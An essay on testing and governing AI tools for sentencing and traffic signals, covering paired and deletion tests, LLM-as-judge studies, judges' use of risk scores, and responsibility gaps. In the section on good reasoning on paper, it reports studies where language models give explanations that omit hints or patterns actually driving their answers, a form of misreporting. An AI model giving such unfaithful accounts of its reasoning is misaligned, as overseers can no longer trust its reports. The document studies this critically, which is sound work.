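Discussions of machine ethics on the road more often concern self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit than traffic signals. These dilemmas come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Martins Martinho (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, compared academic writing on self-driving cars with the industry's reports. Such dilemmas dominated the academic work. The companies alluded to extreme situations but did not address the dilemmas directly.

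Crash dilemmas are a poor model for signal control. In a crash dilemma, the car has a fraction of a second, someone will be hurt whatever it does, and the situation may never occur again. At a junction, the usual stake is half a minute's delay, and the choice recurs all day, so a group that loses in one cycle can go first in the next. Self-driving cars also make routine, recurring choices. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) mentions how much distance a car keeps from other people on the road, which distributes risk among those people on every journey.

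Routine choices can also lead to deaths. Many signals show red in every direction for a second or two between greens, so that the last vehicle can clear the junction. If the chance of a serious collision is one in ten million per cycle, the city with 480,000 cycles a day will have about 18 such collisions a year. If another second of red in every cycle halved that number, it would prevent about nine collisions a year but reduce everyone's green time by roughly 1 per cent. No one could identify the people it saved, and drivers would not know why they were waiting longer. But the council can vote on the change in public, count the collisions over the following years and reverse its decision. The designers of a self-driving car will probably never see enough crashes of one kind to test and revise their choices in this way.

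## Testing the system's reasons and how officials use them

A court cannot count unjust sentences the way a council can count collisions after changing its traffic signals, because nobody has a record of what each offender deserved. It can compare an AI tool's sentencing recommendations with sentences that judges have already settled on, but the tool can match those for bad reasons. The court therefore has to test the tool's reasons as well as its recommendations, and then find out how judges use those reasons.

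### Five tests

The tests go from the easiest to run to the most revealing.

| Test | Sentencing | Traffic signals |
|---|---|---|
| Settled cases | Compare the tool's terms with sentences that an appeal court has upheld | Replay recorded traffic and compare the greens with those the city's engineers approved |
| Paired cases | Change only whether anyone was at home, then only the burglar's postcode | Change only how many people are on the bus, then only which company runs it |
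| Unfamiliar cases | A burglar breaks in to return a laptop he stole the day before | A marathon closes two of the four approaches |
| Reworded cases | Describe the same facts as the defence would, then as the prosecution would | Swap the north and east approaches in the data |
| Deleted reasons | If the tool cites remorse, remove the remorse and run it again | If the log cites a bus, remove the bus and run the cycle again |

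Testing a feature that shouldn't matter takes many paired cases. If changing the postcode alters none of 300 randomly chosen recommendations, the court can be 95 per cent confident that it would alter fewer than about one in a hundred. For unfamiliar cases, a panel of judges has to agree beforehand which answers would be acceptable, and referring the case to a person should usually be one of them.

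A tool can do very well on settled cases and still fail when someone deletes a reason. Suppose a court's guidelines reduce a burglar's sentence by four months for remorse. In 190 of 200 settled cases, the burglar either pleaded guilty and showed remorse or did neither. The tool has learned to take off four months for a guilty plea, but its explanations give remorse as the reason. It therefore agrees with the courts in those 190 cases, or 95 per cent, and its explanations look right in all of them.

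A tester takes the file of a burglar who pleaded guilty and showed remorse. The tool recommends 20 months instead of 24, and its explanation lists remorse as the reason. The tester removes the remorse, and the tool still recommends 20. She puts it back and removes the guilty plea, and the recommendation rises to 24. The tool would therefore recommend four extra months for a remorseful burglar who contests the charge on a point of law, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the explanations.

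Changing a reason can also mislead the tester. Callum's predicted risk added eight months to the 18 he deserved, and the cap then cut the total to 21. If a tester halves the addition, the total before the cap is 22 and the recommendation is still 21, although risk raised his sentence. It falls to 18 only if she removes the whole addition. So before each change, she should work out the expected recommendation from the published rules, or have the tool predict it.

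Researchers have mostly run the first of these tests on language models. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, found that all but one tested the models' verdicts, and three-quarters compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 41 per cent checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, as a judge does when she adjourns for a probation report.

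### A language model and the federal judges

The closest thing to a paired test in court is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026). Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges. The appeal was brought by a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. He argued that the law required his help to have been "specifically directed" at the crimes.

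Spamann and Klöhn had varied two features of the files: whether the precedent supported or rejected the general's argument, and whether the general was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. Only the precedent ought to affect the decision.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of precedent and sympathy. When the precedent went against a sympathetic general, GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, while only 40 per cent of the judges did. Overall, precedent made a significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, while the reverse was true of the judges. The estimates for the judges are rough because only about eight of them decided each combination.

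None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If sympathy did affect their decisions, their explanations would fail the deletion test, like the burglary tool's.

GPT-4o's explanations also failed this test when its instructions were changed. Posner and Saran told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still made no significant difference to its decisions. Precedent no longer did either, yet GPT-4o still cited it in 89 per cent of its explanations. A small effect could go undetected in a hundred runs, but anyone reading those explanations would have thought that precedent determined the decisions.

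Newer models apply the law more reliably, at least when the question is simple. In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a dispute over which state's law governed the damages after a car crash. Kansas capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would have allowed the injured woman her full $750,000. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the state that the experiment's designers counted as legally correct. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did so 52 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 and GPT-4o 90, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored only 50.

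GPT-4.1's score is a good reason to use paired test cases. The model always applied the law of the state where both people lived. That was the expected answer in a South Dakota court, but a Wyoming court has to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. If all the test cases had come from South Dakota, GPT-4.1 would have scored 100 per cent even though its answers didn't depend on which rule the court had to apply.

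Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may not have been mistakes. The law called for the cap on damages in 46 per cent of their cases, but they applied it in 31 per cent. Judges in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which leaves room for judgment. Posner and Saran suspect that some judges used that discretion to get a badly injured woman her full compensation.

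In their first study they went further and concluded that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided much as law students had in the same experiment. This is not very convincing, since experience can also teach judges bad habits, and going easy on likeable defendants may be one.

Neither study is much use to a court for sentencing, where remorse is often a lawful reason for a shorter term and a tool that ignored it would be defective. The court has to write pairs for its own law. It also has to test the model it intends to use, because results varied a good deal between models. When Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes appeal with other models, Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while Llama 4 Scout responded to both.

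### New cases and new wording

A language model's training data probably includes most of the moral dilemmas that philosophers have published, along with commentary on them. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, therefore called for new dilemmas in *Nature* in 2026. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. They worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which they call the facsimile problem (*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, 2026).

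Retired judges could write new sentencing cases for a court to test the tool with. The court would have to keep the cases from the supplier and replace them after use, because a supplier that had seen them could train the tool to pass.

Rewording matters to defendants because some have lawyers who can word their case better than others can. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They changed the text without changing the conflict, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault.

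Altering a small detail of the story, such as the time of day, changed 7.5 per cent of the models' verdicts. That is little more than chance, since 4 to 13 per cent of verdicts differed when the models were given identical text again. But retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3 per cent. If a sentencing tool behaved like this, a burglar's own letter and his lawyer's account of the same facts could lead to different sentences.

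How the researchers asked the question mattered even more. When they changed the order or placement of the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, the verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time. A court therefore has to test the whole setup, including the form and the instructions, and retest it whenever someone edits either.

Newer models seem more consistent in which features they identify as relevant. In 2026, Kilov and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on cases with and without distracting material. Each model's two lists of relevant features averaged 0.80 to 0.86 in similarity, on a scale where 1 means the same, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

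This is encouraging, but Kilov and colleagues point out that a model would also score well if it gave much the same vague list every time. They also didn't ask the models for verdicts. A model could identify the same remorse in both versions of a file and still take off four months in one and two in the other.

### Good reasoning on paper

Benchmarks have begun to score an AI system's reasoning as well as its answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify a particular person who could be hurt, or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. A language model then checks which criteria each piece of reasoning meets. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, both sets of arguments scored about the same, so the criteria don't simply reward one verdict.

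On average, the 14 models in the study met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against one another. On weighing, Qwen3-235B reached 65 per cent, GPT-5 about 52, Claude Opus 4.1 43 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27. A model's results in mathematics or programming were almost no use in predicting how well it would do. This is a warning for sentencing courts, because weighing aggravating and mitigating factors is harder than listing them.

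The smaller models in a family often score higher than the largest, perhaps because they write out more of their steps. If so, the scores partly measure how much of its reasoning a model writes out. They cannot show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

Experiments on that question resemble the deletion test, but they add something instead of removing it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for a new question and gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported using a hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent.

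Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a similar mismatch in moral reasoning. They collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and had another model classify them by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. These run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to universal principles. The reasoning in 86 per cent of the answers belonged to the top two stages, compared with only about a fifth of people's reasoning.

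Some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave lofty justifications for choices that the researchers assigned to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and take it as one sign of "moral ventriloquism", their hypothesis that training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

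Decoupling is weaker evidence of ventriloquism than it seems. Kohlberg classified people's justifications, not their choices, because people at any stage may choose either way. A man might refuse to steal medicine for his dying wife because he fears prison or because he respects the law. A high-minded reason for an ordinary choice therefore needn't be insincere. Turpin's and Chen's experiments are more persuasive because the researchers changed something and observed the effect on the answer.

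A court can do the same with its own tool. With an explicit system, a tester can also set the weight for remorse to zero and check that the recommendation changes by the published amount. A language model has no such weight, so the tester can only alter the facts in the file and repeat the run many times. This shows what the output depends on in those files, but not whether the same is true of others.

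### Does the tool have reasons?

Suppose a tool passes the deletion test, so its recommendation falls by four months when a burglar is sorry. Graff argues in his thesis that it is still misleading to call the burglar's remorse the tool's reason.

Graff argues that AI systems have no motivating reasons, the reasons for which somebody acts, on either of the main accounts of what such reasons are. On one account, they are states of mind, so a judge's reason for a shorter sentence would be her belief that the man is sorry, together with her wish to give him credit for it. On the other, her reason is the remorse itself, as she sees it. If he is right, an explanation that refers to a system's reasons describes something that doesn't exist.

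A judge who reads that a sentencing tool "reduced the term because the offender is sorry" may assume that the tool weighed his remorse and found it sincere, when in fact a probation officer ticked a box after a twenty-minute interview.

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable AI* (2022), Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith argued for explanations that give reasons. They considered cases where an official and a system disagree. If a judge has 24 months in mind and the system recommends 20, she needs to know whether she has overlooked something or the system has counted something she would reject. She can't work this out from a chart showing the influence of fifty inputs, but she can from a reason such as "four months off for remorse", because she can check whether the defendant is sorry and decide whether that should count.

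The two positions can be reconciled, because the judge needs to know which considerations changed the figure, and a tool can report those without having motives. In an explicit system, the reasons belong to the council that chose the weights. The screen could read, "The guidelines take off four months for remorse, which the probation officer recorded on 3 May." The judge would then know whose reason it is and whom to ask about the facts. A language model's explanation would be accurate in this form only if published rules had produced the figure. This is another reason to use the model to find facts and the rules to weigh them.

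### What judges did with risk scores

The best evidence on how judges use advice comes from risk scores, which contain no moral reasons. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges these scores for some felony sentences. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Offenders with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, so judges were paying attention to the scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

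Part of the explanation was that judges kept treating young offenders leniently even though the scores rated them as high risk. The judges had a respectable reason for rejecting the advice selectively, because youth can also lower an offender's blame, as it did Callum's. Their decisions look like errors only if one assumes that they were just trying to predict crime. When the tool gives only a score, neither the court nor a researcher can easily tell this kind of rejection from a mistake or a prejudice. If the tool lists youth and risk separately, the judge can at least record which of them she disagreed with.

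Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported the first, preliminary results, in which the assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

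There were signs, though, that the tool made decisions more lenient for women regardless of their risk, and stricter for men it rated as risky. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. A tool can therefore pass every paired test for sex and still widen the gap between men and women once a judge uses it, and testing the software alone could not reveal this.

A follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and that decisions based on the assessment alone would have been worse than the judges' own. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

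This seems to conflict with what happened in Shanghai, where prosecutors who saw a recommended sentence found it very difficult to depart from it. The most likely explanation is that a judge can simply copy a recommended term, but must still decide what to do with a risk score. Workload and pressure from superiors may also contribute. A tool that recommends a term and gives moral reasons for it would be more like Shanghai's than Dane County's, so the weak effect of risk scores gives little reassurance that officials would not defer to it.

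Officials may also accept advice mainly when it suits their prejudices. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. But in a group of 904, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The researchers didn't find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants. They thought the childcare benefits scandal, which had just broken, might have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the bias could return as memory of the scandal fades, and one trial before launch would not be enough.

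### Help or persuasion

Seeing a system's moral reasons could help a judge spot bad advice. If the screen shows only "20 months", she has to work out the sentence herself to check it. If it also shows four months off for remorse, and she has just watched the man laugh at the householder, she can see the mistake at once. But fluent reasons could also make bad advice more attractive, particularly if a language model can produce equally good reasons for 16 months or 28.

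Experiments with the public give some grounds for worry. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued both ways on different occasions, and people's judgments moved towards whichever advice they read. Eighty per cent said the advice had not affected them. In a later experiment, the same researchers found that people followed advice without reasons just as readily as advice with them. The reasons didn't make the advice more persuasive, but these experiments don't show that they helped anyone resist it either. Judges deciding real cases, with lawyers arguing in front of them, may behave differently.

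A trial to settle the question would need some advice that is wrong. Researchers could write invented burglary files and have a panel of experienced judges agree on an acceptable range for each. Half the recommendations would be sound. The others would contain a fault, such as an old conviction that belongs to somebody else, youth counted twice, or no mention of a sick child at home. Other judges would then sentence the offenders after random assignment to one of three groups:

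- The first group sees only the recommended term.
- The second also sees the considerations that produced it.
- The third sees equally fluent reasons borrowed from a similar case, which had nothing to do with the figure.

The researchers should compare how often judges accept sound and faulty advice. These invented results show why the overall rate of acceptance would be the wrong measure:

| What the judges see | Accept sound advice | Accept faulty advice | Difference |
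|---|---|---|---|
| The term alone | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Reasons that help them judge it | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Reasons that only persuade them | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Overall, judges accept 55 per cent of the advice when the reasons help and 80 per cent when they only persuade, so a supplier that reported acceptance alone would make the worse tool look better. If the borrowed reasons raised acceptance of faulty advice as much as the genuine ones did, that would be strong evidence that the reasons were persuading judges rather than helping them.

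To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 35 per cent in the acceptance of faulty advice, the researchers would need about 170 decisions on faulty advice in each group. If every judge handles ten files, five of them with faulty advice, that means 34 judges in each group and 102 across the three groups. They would need somewhat more in practice, because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar. The experiments that Posner and Saran repeated had only 31 and 61 judges, so several courts would probably have to take part.

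Nobody should give a judge deliberately faulty advice about a real defendant. Once the tool has done well on invented files, a court could show judges the tool's reasons in a random half of real cases and only the recommended term in the rest, as Dane County did with its risk scores. Judges who had not seen the tool's advice could then review a sample from each half. The court could also check whether the reasons had changed sentences more for some groups of defendants than for others.

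## Assigning responsibility for the decision

If a judge accepts faulty advice from a sentencing tool, a burglar may spend four extra months in prison although nobody intended it. The judge relied on a tool the court had approved, the supplier built what the court ordered, and the council that chose the tool's weights never saw the burglar's file. Usually at least one of these excuses fails on investigation, but some philosophers think that with certain machines all of them could be valid. That would leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems unfair to hold anyone responsible because the system's behaviour was outside anyone's knowledge or control.

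### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has four premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible as long as it does that, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else.
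3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody else knows more or has more control than they do.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give the machines up, so society would have to face this responsibility gap. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued that nobody can be held responsible for some of the deaths autonomous weapons cause, because the programmers can't foresee everything the weapon will do, the commanding officer doesn't choose its targets, and nobody can punish a machine. But Sparrow held that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

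In one of Matthias's examples, which is close to traffic control, a learning lift system is meant to minimise waiting and travel time in an office tower. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the meeting he misses costs his company a lot of money. Matthias says the manufacturer could not have predicted or averted this, because the system had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building.

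The manufacturer could have predicted that a system which minimises total waiting would sometimes leave somebody waiting a very long time, even though nobody could have predicted that this executive would be stranded on that day. A drunk driver can't predict whom he will hit either, and nobody thinks this excuses him. A separate rule that sent a lift to anyone who had waited five minutes would have prevented the executive's long wait. The argument that the harm was unpredictable is more convincing where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, for instance if training a language model on one narrow subject changed how it treated people in another.

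Matthias also points out that people can inspect and correct a system made of explicit symbols at any time, whereas a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. His third premise therefore hardly applies to a sentencing tool with published weights. If such a tool adds four months to a sentence for the wrong reason, someone can find the rule that caused the error. It may still be hard to find out who chose the rule and whether that person had the authority to choose it.

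### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of at least four problems.

A culpability gap arises when a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that this gap weakens people's incentive to be careful and makes victims less likely to get compensation. It may also leave victims so frustrated that they look for a scapegoat.

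A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own conduct to each other. One example is a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and can't explain her diagnosis to the patient. She may be blameless and the diagnosis may be right, but the patient still has no explanation for it.

A public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain their agency's decisions to the public. When an agency automates its decisions, much of its officials' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. A legislative committee can summon the head of the agency, but she may not know how the software works, and the contractor who does know may refuse to disclose that information.

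The last gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. Some people don't recognise this duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who believes that her company's products benefit the public and that any damage to people's privacy is somebody else's concern. Others recognise the duty but lack the training to fulfil it or the courage to resist pressure from their superiors.

All of these gaps can arise without machine learning. Political scientists have long written about "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that nobody seems responsible for it. AI adds more people to the process and sometimes makes it harder to see what each of them did. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) divides the concept differently, into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The fourfold division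 is more useful for a public body because each gap needs a different remedy. For example, a victim with medical bills may need both compensation and an explanation, and neither can replace the other.

### Who answers when people delegate

A common reply to Matthias is that people who hand a task to a machine remain responsible for the result. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites the philosopher Deborah Johnson's position that technology alone cannot create a responsibility gap. In her view, a gap appears only if people choose to build and use systems they can't understand or control, which they could choose not to do.

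Schmitz and Bryson reach a similar conclusion by asking what responsibility is for. In a bureaucracy, it works partly by deterrence, because officials want to keep their jobs, rank and liberty, and nobody can switch those desires off. A developer could program software to avoid being deleted, but an operator or attacker could remove that aversion in a moment. Deleting a faulty program may protect the public, but Schmitz and Bryson think it doesn't assign responsibility any more than swatting a fly does.

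This is convincing about the machine, but it doesn't settle which person should answer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against black women, but it gives Herbert no reasons for its advice, and he justifiably believes it is unbiased. He made the decision, yet it would be unfair to blame him for the discrimination. If anyone is to blame, it is probably the people who accredited the system without testing for bias, or who bought one that gave no reasons. The reply to Matthias therefore works only if responsibility can pass from the system's user to the people who put the user in that position.

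Another answer is that everyone involved shares responsibility. The philosopher Sven Nyholm regards a machine's conduct as a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does. This fits a traffic signal well, since councillors, engineers and control-room staff all affect when it turns green. But each of them may assume the others are dealing with any problems, so the city has to tell each person which part they are responsible for.

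Somebody can also accept responsibility in advance. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this for military robots, with a person of high enough standing answering for whatever the robots do. Ministers already do something like this when they answer for mistakes by officials they have never met. Accepting responsibility in advance guarantees that somebody will appear before the committee. But if a minister resigns over a fault she could not have known about, resigning does not correct it.

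Formosa and Ryan think the law can assign responsibility where it would otherwise be unclear. Under strict liability, for instance, a supplier or a city has to pay for an injury even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person gets compensation without proving what happened inside the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating legal rules as a complete solution, because a company can pay damages every year without any of its staff changing how they work.

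Others accept that some gap will remain. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was at fault, and that society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as they can. They would apply the same standard to AI if it reduced the total risk and kept the risk to each person as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that engineers have settled what reasonable care means for bridges, while nobody has yet done so for AI. Their objection is fair for sentencing, where people can't agree how to count the errors, but weaker for traffic signals, which cities can judge by their long records of collisions.

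### Meaningful human control

Most of these answers deal with what happens after a harm. The idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons, is meant to ensure beforehand that someone will be able to answer for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand both what it can do and her own moral responsibility for it.

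These conditions are too abstract to put in a contract. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four practical properties from them, which they illustrated with automated cars and a hiring system. A city could apply them to its traffic signals as follows:

1. **The system has explicit moral limits.** The city states what the controller ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, the controller may shorten a green light for cars but may not release traffic towards somebody on the crossing.
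2. **People and the system have compatible pictures of the situation.** If the controller registers a crowd as one press of the button, the operator needs to know that.
3. **People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires.** An operator who must prevent accidents needs a control that stops the traffic, and enough time to use it.
4. **Someone can link each action of the system to a human decision.** The people who choose the weights know that they are making a moral choice, and an investigator can later work back from a particular red light to that choice.

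The third property has a simple form, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from research on human–machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should not be responsible for more than she has the authority to control, or have authority over more than she is able to control. Suppose a storm sets off alarms at 50 junctions at once, and the operator has 20 seconds to respond before the junctions switch to their emergency plans. If she needs five seconds to check each junction's camera, she can check only four. The city may have given her authority over all 50, but it can't fairly hold her responsible for the other 46. The same is true of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but just approves the system's list.

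Explicit moral reasoning could help most with the fourth property. If the record shows which committee chose a weight, when it did so and what reasons it gave, an investigator doesn't have to reconstruct the decision from code. The committee's members also know while they are deciding that their names will be on the record.

### When the reasons do not settle the answer

Kozlovski objects that both conditions of meaningful human control depend on reasons, and reasons often don't show that one option is best. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone who has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, yet they don't seem exactly equal. Philosophers often test for equality by improving one option a little. If the two careers were equal, another £100 a year for lawyers would make law the better choice, but it usually wouldn't.

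The council with one flat may have been in this position. If family B had waited one more month, few people would think this settled its claim against a family about to become homeless. A program that gives homelessness 0.6 and B's needs 0.7 produces a winner anyway. Kozlovski objects that using such numbers can mean inventing a unit of measurement where none exists. He finds it absurd to imagine software calculating the ideal response to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. A commander could reasonably negotiate or punish, and more computing power would not reveal which was correct.

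This makes tracking difficult, because a system can respond to all the relevant reasons and still have no basis for its choice. It makes tracing difficult too. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A because she is younger. Her doctor can confirm that age is an acceptable reason, which may be enough to show that nobody did anything wrong. But there were also good reasons to choose patient B, and the doctor can't tell him why the reasons for choosing A prevailed. Kozlovski adds that officials may be less likely to challenge a recommendation when several answers are reasonable, so the choice gradually stops being theirs.

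When reasons run out, an elected council has a partial answer that a person choosing a career lacks. It can vote, and the vote gives officials a reason they did not have before. They can then tell Family B that the council put homelessness first, on what date and by what majority. This explanation is honest even if the opposite vote would have been just as reasonable. Kozlovski discusses a similar view from the philosopher Ruth Chang, that people can create new reasons by committing themselves to one of two options. But the council has to make the commitment. If a programmer breaks the tie with a default setting, nobody has committed to anything, and the record should not suggest that the reasons decided the case.

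### Ethics sinks

Some organisations hide the fact that nobody has made the choice. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that lets responsibility disappear into a system, which they define as a responsibility gap masked by the belief that the machine is a moral agent. An official who tells a claimant that "the system has decided" may sincerely think she has named whoever is responsible.

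Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI does not make ethics sinks inevitable, because people choose to buy a system without logs, let the supplier keep its workings secret, or give it a human-sounding voice, and they could choose otherwise. They want an organisation that creates an ethics sink to look plainly negligent. They think AI should work like a bureaucracy's procedures and files, which increase what officials can do but bear no responsibility for it. They compare such systems to muscles and ligaments, which move a body but do not direct it.

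They set three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy:

- Clear and just lines of accountability must lead to people for every decision that the system affects.
- The people who use the system must be able to check that its outputs are correct and appropriate.
- The system must not weaken either the bureaucracy's legitimacy, meaning its faithful execution of the law, or its stewardship, meaning its ability to keep the state stable over the long term.

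The second condition is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that officials can check a system from its inputs and outputs without understanding its mechanism. In their example, software finds the points on which two documents disagree, and an official can check its results by reading both documents. When a tool recommends a criminal sentence, there is no agreed right answer, so a judge can check only the steps behind the recommendation, and only if the tool lists them. At a junction, the city can check whether the controller followed its published limits.

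The third condition rules out some systems that would pass the other two. An agency could name a responsible official and check every output, yet still become unable to function without one supplier. Schmitz and Bryson warn that the supplier might go bankrupt, lose interest or use its position to extract concessions.

### Whether reasons move the blame

A system that states moral reasons may look like a moral agent, and so create the confusion that Schmitz and Bryson describe. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, tested how people assign responsibility for bail decisions in two studies of about 200 Americans each. In the first, either an AI program or a human advised a judge on whether to grant bail. In the second, either the program or a human judge made the decision.

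Each participant read eight cases based on real defendants from the COMPAS data that ProPublica published. The cases varied in whether the defendant got bail and whether he reoffended. Participants then said how much they agreed with statements, for example that the adviser should justify its advice or that it deserved blame for the outcome. The statements covered eight kinds of responsibility, including having a task, having the authority to do it, and owing compensation.

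Participants in these studies thought human judges and advisers had more responsibility than AI programs for protecting defendants or preventing crime, and more of the skill and authority needed to do it. Oddly, they still blamed AI and humans to a similar degree when things went wrong. They also expected an AI decision-maker to justify itself as much as a human judge. However, they gave little blame to either, and the researchers didn't ask them about the developer or the court. The studies therefore show that people will blame an AI program, but not whether this reduces the blame they place on the developer or the court.

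In 2022, Lima and colleagues argued that explanations could make this worse. People blame someone partly for acting on bad reasons, so a program that gives reasons after each decision may seem a more suitable target for blame than one that gives none. Explanations may also shift blame to the person affected. If a bank's software tells an applicant that he would have got the loan with £5,000 more in savings, the refusal can seem to be his fault, even if he had no way to save the money. A supplier that wanted to avoid blame could write its explanations to encourage either impression. Lima and colleagues recommend systems that people can understand from the start, and explanations that don't present the algorithm as the decision-maker.

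*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people that tested part of this argument. In the first, 209 participants read about Taylor, a software developer whom a company's AI system had rejected for a job. The system gave one group no explanation for the rejection. Its explanation to a second group was that Taylor lacked experience, and to a third that she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved.

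The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed anyone. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system. In the second experiment, a hospital's system gave low priority to a woman with symptoms of a heart attack. In some versions of the story she died, which increased blame for the hospital most. Again, an ordinary explanation did not lead people to blame the machine instead of the humans.

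This is evidence, though not conclusive, against both the worry that explanations shift blame to the machine and the hope that they make it easier to see which humans are responsible. The explanations were one sentence long, and the groups were too small to detect anything less than a moderate effect. Three fluent paragraphs from a language model defending its recommendation might have a different effect. In the first experiment, people who mentioned the developer or the company when explaining their ratings blamed the system less. They may have held that view already, but the finding gives public bodies another reason to write "the council's guidelines take off four months" rather than "I took off four months".

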